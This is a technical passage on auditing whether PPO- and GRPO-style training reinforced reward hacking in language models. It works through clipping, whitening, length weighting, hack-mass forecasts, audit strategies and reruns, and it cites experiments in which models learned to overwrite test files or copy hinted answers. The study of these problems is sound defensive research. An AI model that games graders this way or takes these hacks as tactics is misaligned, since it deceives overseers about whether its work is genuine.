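Many PPO implementations whiten the advantages before the update by subtracting the average over all tokens in the batch and dividing by the standard deviation. Only the subtraction can change an advantage's sign, and it makes a positive advantage negative if it is below the batch average. For example, if the policy is improving faster than the critic's predictions adjust, most rewards are higher than predicted and the average advantage is positive. With an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the late checkpoint's advantage of +0.05 becomes −0.20.

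Whitening can also turn a penalized hack's negative advantage positive. It subtracts the average advantage over all tokens in the batch, so long responses count for more. Suppose half the rollouts in a batch pass after 100 tokens, with an advantage of +0.5 at each token, and the other half fail after 300 tokens, with −0.5 at each. The average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. If the penalized hack's deciding token has an advantage of −0.10, whitening changes it to +0.35, and that token's term in the update makes the hack more likely.

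Like other baselines, the batch average has little effect on the expected direction of the update, but it changes which sampled tokens are upweighted. To see which tokens were upweighted, the auditor should use the whitened advantages, since the trainer passed those to PPO's clipping rule. To reconstruct these values, the auditor needs the advantages of every token the trainer included in the average, not only those of the hacks.

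## Checking what the optimizer did with the advantage

A hack's advantage is only an input to the update, so an auditor also has to trace how the trainer and optimizer used it. The trainer may clip some of the hack's tokens, drop the whole rollout or weight it by length, and the optimizer then combines the result with gradients from earlier batches.

### Clipping

Sampling rollouts is expensive, so trainers usually make several updates from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that plain policy-gradient updates often change the policy destructively when repeated on the same data. Their remedy, which GRPO also uses, tracks the ratio

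r = π_new(token) / π_old(token),

where π_old is the policy that sampled the token and π_new is the current one. Each token adds

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

to the objective. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

When the clipped value is the smaller one, the term is constant and its gradient is zero. This happens when a token has a positive advantage and its ratio is above the upper limit, or a negative advantage and its ratio is below the lower limit. Otherwise, the term's gradient is r·A times the gradient of the token's log-probability.

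Suppose the old policy gave the token that starts a hack a probability of 0.30. In one case, the hack is the only pass in a group of 16 and has an advantage of +3.75. In the other, it is one of four caught hacks with the reflected penalty and has an advantage of −1.68.

| Current probability | Ratio | Weight if A = +3.75 | Weight if A = −1.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.7 | +2.63 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.9 | +3.38 | −1.51 |
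| 0.30 | 1.0 | +3.75 | −1.68 |
| 0.33 | 1.1 | +4.13 | −1.85 |
| 0.39 | 1.3 | 0 | −2.18 |

If other rollouts have pushed the upweighted hack's token down to 0.21, the hack still contributes a gradient that pulls it back up. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains that this is why the objective takes a minimum. With clipping alone, a token would lose its gradient even after the policy had moved the wrong way.

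At the first update after sampling, the current policy is identical to the one that generated the rollouts, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, allows several updates from the same rollouts, so a hack can contribute to the early updates before its ratios reach a clipping limit. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a GRPO variant of the same name, splits 8,192 rollouts into 16 minibatches and makes one update from each. The trainer therefore uses each rollout only once, and the ratios for a hack in the last minibatch may already be past the limit by then.

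If the trainer clipped a token in the hack that had a positive advantage, the token's probability had already risen by more than 20% since sampling. Clipping kept the rollout from raising it further but did not reverse the rise.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that clipping usually affects fewer than 1% of tokens in GRPO training. However, the upper limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. In the *DAPO* experiments, the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The token that starts a new hack may well be this unlikely, so an auditor should check whether it was clipped, even if the overall clipping rate is low.

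DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28 to give unlikely tokens more room, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A hack token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.25 contributes to the update under DAPO but not under the usual limits. GSPO, another variant, calculates one ratio for the whole response, so clipping can remove an entire hack from an update. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GSPO clips a much larger share of tokens than GRPO does.

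### Dropped groups and masked rollouts

DAPO also drops groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The advantages in these groups are usually zero, but they can be nonzero because the filter counts passes, while the advantages depend on the final rewards, which in DAPO include a penalty for long responses. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group pass by hacking, and one loses half a point for length. An auditor would calculate an advantage of −3.75 for the long hack and +0.25 for each of the others, even though the trainer dropped the group and none of its rollouts contributed to the update.

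The length penalty in *DAPO* grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. The paper also tests a simpler option, masking truncated rollouts, which removes their terms from the update. The auditor should check whether the trainer calculated the group mean before masking. If it did, a masked rollout containing the hack still changed the advantages of the other rollouts in its group.

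An auditor can't tell from the algorithm's name which of these steps ran. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), for example, describes training with DAPO but leaves out the group filter. The auditor needs the run's configuration, or preferably the code.

### Length weighting

Two hacks with the same advantage can change the policy by different amounts if their lengths differ. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts, so each token in a long rollout counts for less. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, and also leaves the standard deviation out of the advantage.

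The table compares two hacks in a group of eight rollouts with 4,000 tokens in total. Both hacks have an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1, and Dr. GRPO's constant is 2,000. The weights are in thousandths.

| Averaging rule | Each token, 100-token hack | Each token, 1,000-token hack | Whole 100-token hack | Whole 1,000-token hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.25 | 0.125 | 125 | 125 |
| DAPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 | 250 |
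| Dr. GRPO | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 6.25 | 62.5 |

Under GRPO, the two hacks have the same total weight, but the first token of the short hack gets ten times the weight of the first token of the long one. Under the other two rules, the first tokens get equal weight, and the long hack has ten times the total weight of the short one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short responses among those with positive advantages and long ones among those with negative advantages. Training would therefore reinforce short hacks most strongly, and a penalty would have the least effect per token on long ones. They also found the same division by length in five open-source PPO codebases, although PPO's published objective doesn't include it.

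Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* considers the effect on GRPO minor, because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a step. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) attributes unstable training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base to this effect, because that model's responses to the same prompt varied a lot in length. Groups that contain hacks could resemble the Qwen case, since a hack that skips the work can be much shorter than an honest attempt.

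### A separate KL term

GRPO's original loss includes a KL penalty alongside the advantage term. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The gradient of this penalty adds β(x − 1) to the token's weight, where β is the penalty's coefficient.

In the PPO example, β was 0.05 and the penalty took 0.29 off the hack token's reward. GRPO's penalty term would lower that token's weight by only about 0.05, which is negligible next to an advantage of +3.75. The term can't lower a hack token's weight by more than β, however small a probability the reference model gives the token.

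The KL term also applies to tokens that clipping has removed and to groups with equal rewards, unless the trainer drops those groups. It can therefore slightly change the probability of a hack even when the hack's advantage contributed nothing to the update. DAPO leaves the term out, as do Liu and colleagues.

### Shared openings

*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training updates opening tokens that several responses share. The update depends on the sum of those responses' weighted advantages. If the whole group shares the opening and every token has the same weight, this sum is zero at the first update because the group's advantages sum to zero.

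GRPO's length weighting prevents this cancellation. Suppose a group has eight hacks of 100 tokens with advantages of +0.97 and eight honest failures of 400 tokens with advantages of −0.97, and all 16 open with the same sentence. Each hack pushes that sentence's probability up four times as hard as each failure pushes it down, so the net upward push is six times as large as one hack's. An auditor who saw the probability rise might think the sentence was part of the hack, although the honest failures contain it too.

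If only the hacks share an opening, training makes that opening more likely. If some honest failures share it too, their terms in the update offset part of the increase. Both cases require the openings to match exactly, because a token's probability depends on all the text before it.

Fontana and colleagues show that a similar cancellation makes the reward-dependent part of GRPO's loss exactly zero at the first update, although its gradient generally isn't zero.

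### What AdamW does with the gradient

Developers usually pass the gradient to AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. It moves the parameter in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100 for the whole run, the numerator and denominator both grow 100-fold, so the step stays the same.

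GRPO's division by the standard deviation already cancels such a change, so the result from Fontana and colleagues matters more for methods without that division, such as Dr. GRPO. The result holds only if there is no KL term, whose relative strength would change, and if the small constant AdamW adds to the denominator is negligible. That constant is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵, which can be comparable to small gradients.

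Small advantages throughout a run are weak evidence that training changed the policy only a little. A penalty on hacks can still affect what the policy learns, because it changes some rewards relative to others.

The running average of the gradient also gives AdamW momentum, which can carry the policy past the clipping limit. Fontana and colleagues calculate that if clipping removes the whole gradient late in a run with typical settings, the next step is still about 92% as large as the last one before clipping, and the fifth is about two thirds as large. In real runs, clipping usually removes the gradient from only a small share of the tokens, and the other tokens' gradients also affect the direction of the step.

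Momentum also makes it harder to attribute a change to one batch. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, earlier gradients have 90% of the weight in the running average. If the auditor compares the checkpoints just before and after an update, much of the difference may therefore come from earlier batches.

### Whether clipping explains what a model learned

Some researchers had reported that Qwen-Math models improved at mathematics even when training rewarded responses at random. With random rewards, a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, whatever it contains. One explanation was that clipping caused the improvement. Its upper limit lets the probability of a likely token rise by more than that of an unlikely one, so clipping might amplify whatever the model already tended to do.

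To test whether clipping explains why random rewards can improve accuracy, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped terms were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping doesn't explain the improvement.

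Clipping made the responses less varied. The policy's entropy, which measures this variety, fell with clipping and rose without it. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy fell sharply.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed the ratio and clipping from GRPO. Average scores on English mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 1 point on three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the negative advantages left the smallest model with a score of 17.0, compared with 25.6 under ordinary GRPO and 19.8 before training.

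Neither study measured hacking, but both suggest that clipping is unlikely to create a new hack. Clipping could still strengthen a hack that is already common by making the policy less varied. The result for negative advantages is also a reason to include the honest failures in an audit.

### A checklist for one hack

1. Check that the trainer used the rollout. If it dropped the group or masked the rollout, the hack **did not contribute**.
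2. Find the advantage that the trainer used in the update, after any penalties and whitening. Under PPO, use the advantage at the token where the policy committed to the hack. If it is zero, the hack **did not contribute**.
3. Calculate that token's ratio at every update that used the rollout. For GSPO, use the ratio of the whole response.
4. Exclude the updates where the advantage was positive and the ratio was above the upper limit, or the advantage was negative and the ratio was below the lower limit. If no updates remain, the hack **did not contribute**.
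5. Record any KL term separately. If other rollouts share the text up to and including the token, also record their combined push on it.
6. For each remaining update, multiply the advantage by the ratio and the length weight, then add up the results. If the sum is positive, the hack **contributed up**. If it is negative, the hack **contributed down**.

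## Testing whether hacking became more likely

Both a hack's own term in the update and the other rollouts in the batch affect the hack's probability. The hack can therefore become more likely even if its advantage is zero or negative, and less likely even if its advantage is positive. To find out whether training reinforced the hack, an auditor has to compare how likely the policy was to produce it before and after training.

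### A hack that gains without a positive advantage

Suppose that on some prompt the policy hacks with probability 0.2, solves the problem with probability 0.2 and fails without hacking with probability 0.6. A correct solution earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The developer has cut the hack's reward to 0.25, which equals the average reward, so the hack's advantage is zero.

The policy is a softmax with a separate score for each response. The expected gradient for a score is the response's probability times its advantage. To first order, one exact gradient step of size η has these effects:

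| Response | Probability | Advantage | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.06η |
| Correct solution | 0.2 | +0.75 | +0.15η | +0.21η |
| Honest failure | 0.6 | −0.25 | −0.15η | −0.09η |

The last column shows each response's change in score minus the probability-weighted average change of −0.06η. The average score falls because the failure's score drops by as much as the correct solution's rises, and the failure is three times as common. The hack's score stays the same while the average falls, so the hack becomes more probable.

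Cutting the hack's reward further makes its advantage negative, but hacking still grows until the cut is much larger:

| Hack's reward | Hack's advantage | Change in hack's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | +0.60 | +0.216η |
| 0.25 | 0 | +0.060η |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.050η |
| 0 (the failure reward) | −0.20 | +0.008η |
| −1 (the reflected penalty) | −1.00 | −0.200η |

Any reward below 0.25 gives the hack a negative advantage, but only a reward below about −0.04 makes hacking less likely.

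A hack with a positive advantage can become less likely when correct solutions are common. Suppose the probabilities are 0.05 for the hack, 0.6 for the correct solution and 0.35 for the failure, and the hack earns full reward. The hack and the correct solution both have an advantage of +0.35, but the hack's log-probability falls by 0.03η. The correct solution is twelve times as common, so its score rises twelve times as fast, which lowers the hack's probability.

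Language models don't have a separate score for each response, so their rollouts can affect each other in other ways. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct responses often gain very little probability under GRPO, and sometimes lose some, because training also pushes against incorrect ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds that the effect is strongest when the model's internal representations of incorrect and correct responses are similar, or when the model gave the incorrect responses a low probability. Both papers are about correct responses, but a rewarded hack could lose probability in the same way if it resembles penalized hacks in its group.

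### When hacks crowd out correct solutions

If hacks and correct solutions earn the same reward, their advantages can't tell an auditor which will spread. Moya and colleagues derive a condition that can. They divide responses into hacks (H), correct solutions (G) and rejected responses (N), and ask when the hacked share q, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks, will grow. For each class, s̄ is the gradient of the log of its total probability, which points in the direction that makes the class more likely. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability in infinitely small steps, the hacked share grows exactly when

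(s̄_H − s̄_G)·(s̄_G − s̄_N) + q‖s̄_H − s̄_G‖² > 0.

The hacked share grows fastest in the direction s̄_H − s̄_G. Training moves the policy in the direction (1 − q)s̄_G + q·s̄_H − s̄_N, away from rejected responses and towards the average accepted one. The share grows if the inner product of these two directions is positive, and expanding that product gives the two terms in the condition.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when moving from rejected responses towards correct ones also favors hacks over correct responses. In the coding environment, this could happen if many correct solutions overwrite the tests, because learning from them would teach the policy to do the same, and every hack requires it. The term can also be negative, in which case learning to solve the task works against hacking.

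The second term is hack bias. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so this term is never negative. It grows as hacks become more common, which can make them more common still.

For the three-response softmax, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. The hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses, which is why the hack at 5% became less likely relative to the correct solution at 60%.

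When the condition holds, the overall probability of hacking rises too, because the acceptance probability never falls in this idealized training. But hacking can also become more common while its share of accepted responses falls, if correct solutions grow faster than hacks. The condition applies only to the current policy, since the gradients change during training.

In simulations with a small neural network, the grader initially accepted two thirds of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were hacks, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start, even though the acceptance rate rose in all three cases.

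Moya and colleagues then tried GRPO on Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits according to rules in the prompt, producing a twelve-digit answer, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, using eight responses to each of two prompts per round. The table shows averages over five seeds on test prompts.

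| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the grader | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks | 39.1% | 97.2% |
| Hacks as a share of accepted responses | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five seeds showed the same changes, and so did runs that started from a different fine-tuning mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

These runs show that the sign of an advantage isn't enough to tell whether a behavior became more likely. With pass/fail rewards and no penalty, correct solutions never had a negative advantage, and they had the same advantage as any hack in their group. They still became about fourteen times rarer. This may have happened because hacks were more common at the start, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers had also made the hack easy by teaching it in advance and putting it in every prompt.

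### Hack mass as a forecast

An auditor can add up the hacks' advantages instead of looking at them one at a time. Li and colleagues define what we can call the hack mass as

J = Σ (1/K) Σ Aᵢ,

where the inner sum covers the hacks in one group and the outer sum covers the groups in the batch. (This J is unrelated to the average reward.) A group of 16 with four uncaught hacks and twelve honest failures contributes 4 × 1.68 / 16 = +0.42. If the developer catches all four and applies the reflected penalty, the group contributes −0.42.

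In a softmax with only two actions, the sign of the expected unscaled hack mass shows whether hacking becomes more or less likely. With a third action, it may not. In the first example, hacking becomes more likely even though the hack mass is zero on average, because hack mass measures the push on the hack's own score and leaves out the effect of the other scores.

Li and colleagues tested how well the sign of the hack mass predicts the outcome of real training. For each run, they took the starting checkpoint and a fixed set of rollouts on about 1,000 prompts. They applied the run's rules for catching and penalizing hacks to these rollouts and calculated the hack mass without training the model. They predicted that training would reduce hacks to below 2% of rollouts in the last ten steps if the hack mass was negative, and that at least 10% would still be hacks if it was positive.

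| Runs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Preregistered runs in both environments | 13 of 16 |
| Main coding comparison, with its unpenalized and fully checked runs | 13 of 13 |
| Countdown-Code, low-pass and full checking | 6 of 6 |
| Coding runs with a penalty reward of −11.5, checking 40% of passes | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 33 of 39 |

The three runs that missed their preregistered predictions all ended between the two thresholds. Two were predicted to suppress hacking but ended with it at 2.19% and 3.44%. The third was predicted to leave hacking in place but ended with it at 7.9%. This third run combined a very large penalty with few checks, and it suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before hacking rose again. Li and colleagues continued the run and separately predicted that hacking would stay below 10%, but it reached 40.5%. The count of 39 doesn't include this failed prediction.

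The other three misses were in the group with a penalty reward of −11.5. Two runs had a hack mass of −0.002, too close to zero for the sign to mean much, and hacking persisted in both. Two other runs had a hack mass of −0.067. Hacking fell in one seed but ended at 13.7% in the other.

The 33 correct predictions out of 39 are weaker evidence than they look. Going by the reported outcomes, always predicting suppression would have been right in 23 of the 39 runs, and in 10 of the 16 preregistered ones. Runs that share rules and a starting checkpoint but use different seeds also get essentially the same prediction, so there were far fewer than 39 independent tests. The count leaves out several designs that Li and colleagues never scored this way, including those that gave caught hacks the failure reward. They acknowledge that they did not compare hack mass with any simple predictor.

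### Low-pass and random audits

The main coding comparison is the best evidence that hack mass captures something useful. Li and colleagues use "audit" to mean running the stronger check on a rollout during training. In every audited run in this comparison, they audited about a third of the passing rollouts and gave caught hacks the reflected penalty, but they varied how they chose which passes to audit. Low-pass audits start with the groups that have the fewest passes, while random audits choose either groups or single passes at random.

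| Audits | Hacks in the last ten steps, seeds 1 to 3 | Hacks on held-out problems, seeds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass groups | 0.08%, 0%, 0.16% | 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Random groups | 36.33%, 51.68%, 45.00% | 50.8%, 62.2%, 49.1% |
| Random single passes | 45.62%, 49.92%, 55.78% | not reported |
| None (one seed) | 53.40% | not reported |

All runs began from a checkpoint that hacked in 24.2% of training rollouts and 14.9% of responses to held-out problems. With random audits, hacking increased substantially, even though the developers checked thousands of rollouts and the penalty reduced the probability of the hacks they caught. Low-pass audits nearly eliminated hacking with about half as many checks.

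Auditing low-pass groups works better than auditing random groups because each check removes more of the push towards hacking. A lone hack in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.75, and one check can turn this into −3.75. If a group has twelve hacks, each has an advantage of +0.56, and reversing them all takes twelve checks. Low-pass groups also contained more hacks per pass. In the first five steps, 55–63% of low-pass audits found a hack, compared with 44–46% of audits of random groups.

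We can use these figures to test a simple way of predicting whether hacking will persist, which is to check whether hacks earn more on average than honest failures. If random audits found hacks about as often as they occurred among all passes, low-pass audits caught roughly 43% of hacks early in training. Under that assumption, the average hack earned about 0.95 with low-pass audits and 1.5 with random audits, both more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. We would therefore have predicted that hacking would persist in both cases, whereas we could have correctly distinguished them using hack mass.

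One seed in Countdown-Code gave the same contrast, with hacking at 0.08% after low-pass audits and 50.12% after random ones. Low-pass audits can also fail if there are too few. In the coding environment, auditing a fifth of the passes suppressed hacking in two seeds, but auditing a tenth left hacking at 40.2% and 45.0%. The sign of the hack mass predicted all four outcomes.

### A lower hack mass that trained worse

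Li and colleagues also tried to lower the hack mass further with a rule that could audit part of a group. The rule estimated from earlier audits how many of the passes were hacks, and set the number to check accordingly. On fixed rollouts, it gave a lower hack mass than low-pass audits. In a preregistered run from a later checkpoint, its hack mass was also lower in every phase of training, but hacking ended at 47.81%, compared with 31.25% for low-pass audits.

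To find the reason, they estimated the gradient of the total hack probability and measured how far each rule's update moved the policy in that direction. In eight batches, the new rule's hack mass was 0.043 lower (standard error 0.006), but the difference in movement was only 0.0003 (standard error 0.0004). Eight more batches with a different sampling method also showed a lower hack mass and no detectable difference in movement.

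Hack mass doesn't distinguish between the hacks in a group, though they may push the shared parameters in different directions. When Li and colleagues shuffled the advantages among the hacks in each group, the hack mass stayed the same, but the movement towards hacking typically changed by 2.2 times its average size in the first set of batches and 0.85 times in the second. They don't claim that this caused the worse training result, but a more negative hack mass doesn't show that one training method suppresses hacking better than another.

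### Correct solutions that carry the hack

Hack mass also excludes correct solutions that overwrite the tests, even though training can upweight the overwriting along with the solution. If the policy later overwrites the tests on a problem it can't solve, the result is a hack.

Suppose a group of 16 contains four caught hacks with the failure reward, four correct solutions that overwrite the tests, and eight honest failures. Each correct solution has an advantage of +1.68 and every other rollout has −0.56. The hack mass is −0.14, but the same sum over all eight rollouts that overwrite the tests is +0.28. With the reflected penalty, that second sum would be zero. An auditor should therefore calculate the sum over all hack attempts, including those in correct solutions, as well as over the hacks alone.

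In the last ten steps of the coding run without penalties, 36.95% of rollouts were correct solutions, and all of these solutions defined their own tests. By then, any reward for a correct solution also rewarded an attempt to hack.

This also affects how an auditor should choose test problems. Li and colleagues divided held-out problems into thirds according to how often the starting checkpoint solved them, and tested the policies trained with random group audits:

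| Problems | Hacks | Hack attempts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 1.90% | 98.60% | 97.47% |
| Hardest third | 31.83% | 94.00% | 60.27% |

On the easy problems, the policies almost always overwrote the tests but rarely needed to. An auditor who tested only those problems and counted only hacks would conclude that the policies rarely hacked.

### Growth from a few examples

A policy can also start reinforcement learning with a tendency to hack that is too weak for an ordinary test to detect. Khalifa and colleagues used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write about 16,000 solutions for Countdown-Code. They kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which were hacks. They fine-tuned several models on these solutions and then trained them with GRPO.

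After Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the models hacked in almost none of their responses. During GRPO, their hack rates rose to between 80% and 90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Neither model learned to hack from GRPO alone. When the researchers removed the hacks from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeated the GRPO training, hacking stayed near zero. For that model, the increase depended on both the examples of hacking and the reinforcement learning.

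Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero with the same data and rewards, so growth wasn't inevitable. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the proportion of hacks in the fine-tuning data for three smaller models, using 2,000 examples of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. The models began hacking later when the proportion was 5%. At that proportion, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at hacking in about 19% of responses, compared with roughly half at the higher proportions.

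An auditor who finds no hacks before reinforcement learning can't conclude that reinforcement learning created the behavior from nothing. They also need to look at the earlier training data, or rerun training without the suspicious examples.

### Log-probabilities before and after an update

The direct checks range from comparisons of two checkpoints, which take little compute, to controlled reruns. The check that takes the least compute is to calculate the log-probabilities of a fixed set of hack transcripts under the policy before and after an update. In the first softmax example, this would show the increase of 0.06η that the hack's advantage does not show. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* uses the same comparison for correct responses.

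The auditor should add up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, given the same prompt and tool outputs each time. Correct solutions and honest failures for the same prompts are useful for comparison. If the hacks became more likely while the correct solutions and honest failures became less likely, the change probably isn't just the policy becoming more confident in everything it writes.

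The main weakness is that a policy can hack in many ways, and the transcripts cover only some of them. Suppose the policy hacks in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of 10%. Training lowers A to 2% and raises B to 28%, so the total rises from 20% to 30%. Half the hacks sampled from the old policy use A, and the average log-probability of the sample falls by 0.29. An auditor who used only those transcripts would think hacking had become less likely.

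Sampling hacks from both policies solves part of this problem. By Jensen's inequality, the average change in log probability for hacks sampled from the old policy is never more than the change in the log of the total hack probability, and the average for hacks from the new policy is never less. In the example, the two averages are −0.29 and +0.85, and the true change is +0.41. Hacking became more likely if the first average is positive, and less likely if the second is negative. The auditor needs enough samples and accurate labels, and needs to sample from each policy's full distribution, without changing the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. The two averages also move further apart as the policies diverge, so the method works best on checkpoints that are close together.

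### Hack rates at successive checkpoints

A more direct test is to have each checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts, run the stronger check on the responses, and count the hacks. This covers both old and new ways of hacking, provided the check can detect them. It takes more computation and can miss small changes. With 2,000 independent responses per checkpoint, an increase from 1% to 2% is about 2.6 times its standard error. Several responses to the same problem carry less information than independent ones, so the auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems.

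The sampling settings must also stay the same across checkpoints. Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3% of responses when Khalifa and colleagues always took its most likely next token, but in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. An auditor who changed the temperature between checkpoints could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of training.

In the first softmax example, hacking becomes more likely, but the probability of a correct solution grows faster, so hacks make up a smaller share of passing responses. The auditor should therefore report hacks as a percentage of all responses and of passing responses, along with the rate of hack attempts.

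Testing on other tasks can show whether the behavior has spread. Khalifa and colleagues gave their Countdown-Code models problems from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and had a GPT-5-nano judge look for solutions that exploited the visible tests. The share of solutions passing those tests that the judge flagged rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B over fine-tuning and GRPO combined. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after GRPO. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to rewrite the test file, but on HumanEval the models copied expected answers into their programs, a hack that transcripts from the training environment would not have covered.

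If the hack rate rises between two checkpoints, hacking became more likely during that part of training. However, other rollouts could have caused the rise instead of the rewarded hacks.

### Tracing the change to particular rollouts

Data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a change. For a plain policy-gradient step of size η, the first-order effect of rollout i on the log of the total hack probability is

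η Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ)·s̄_H,

where s̄_H is the gradient of that log-probability. In the first softmax example, the honest failures account for 0.054η of the hack's expected gain, the correct solutions account for 0.006η, and the hacks themselves account for none of it.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced a method for attributing PPO updates to the rollouts used in them. The method scores each record's influence within one round of training, and using these scores to filter out harmful records made training more efficient. An auditor could score influence on the probability of the hack and check whether the most influential rollouts were hacks, correct solutions that overwrote the tests, or something else.

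Scores for a single round don't measure a record's effect on later rounds. *RL-IF* (2026) instead estimates what would have happened over several rounds without a given record. It separates the record's effect on optimization from its effect on which data the policy samples next. The second effect could be large for the first successful hacks in a run, because they make later batches more likely to contain hacks that training can reward.

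These scores are approximations, and *RL-IF* relies on a first-order estimate. An auditor can use them to decide which rollouts to investigate, but a claim about what caused the hacking is stronger if a rerun confirms it.

### Rerunning training without the reward for hacking

The strongest check is to repeat part of the training without rewarding the hacks. The auditor should:

1. Start two runs from a checkpoint saved before hacking grew, with the same optimizer state, settings and order of prompts.
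2. Leave the rewards unchanged in one run. In the other, give every labelled hack the failure reward before the trainer calculates the advantages.
3. Train both for the same number of steps, and measure hacks and hack attempts on the same held-out prompts.
4. Repeat the pair with several seeds.

The second run shows what would have happened if the grader had rejected the hacks. Hacks still get negative advantages in groups with correct solutions, so the run isn't perfectly neutral. To see what happens when hacks provide no training signal, the auditor can remove them before the trainer calculates each group's baseline. Setting only the hacks' advantages to zero isn't enough, because their rewards would still affect the other rollouts' advantages. Both versions still reward correct solutions that overwrite the tests, so a third run that leaves out those solutions would help if hack attempts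 keep increasing.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test in the coding environment. Hacking more than doubled in the run that rewarded hacks as usual, but it ended below its starting rate in all three seeds when they gave every hack the failure reward. This is good evidence that rewarding hacks caused the increase, although the run that rewarded them as usual had only one seed.

The runs with the failure reward varied widely between seeds, so a single pair of runs could mislead. Even if hacking is higher with the reward in all three pairs, three differences would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time by chance. Six pairs would have to agree to bring this below 5%, unless the auditor also uses the size of the differences. Intervals calculated from the rollouts within one run don't replace additional seeds, because they don't account for chance differences in which hacks the policy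 finds early.

Each 40-step run in Li and colleagues' experiments took about two hours on one GPU, so six pairs of runs would take about a day. For a much larger model, the auditor may only have enough compute for short reruns around the point where hacking began to grow.

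## Stating the finding in an audit or safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. AI developers have started to adopt them for training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

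An audit of hacks supports one claim in a safety case, that training did or did not strengthen a particular misbehavior. Other parts of the case have to show how much harm the misbehavior could do and whether monitoring would catch it.

### Average reward as evidence about training

Anthropic has published hypothetical sketches of safety cases, including one that tries to show that training did not encourage deception. The imagined developers first adjust the model so that it deceives in 10–90% of samples. It reasons in a scratchpad hidden from the model that assigns the rewards, and a weaker model labels the reasoning as deceptive or not. The developers then find that:

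- deceptive samples earn less on average than the others
- no cluster of similar deceptive samples earns more than the average non-deceptive cluster
- deception becomes rarer over training.

Only the last result measures a change in the policy. The first can mislead if the samples come from prompts of different difficulty. Suppose 1,000 honest rollouts on easy prompts earn a reward of 1 each. On hard prompts, 100 hacks earn 0.5 each after a penalty, and 900 honest failures earn 0. Hacks average 0.50 and all other rollouts average 0.53, so training appears to discourage hacking. But any hack that shares a GRPO group with an honest failure has a positive advantage.

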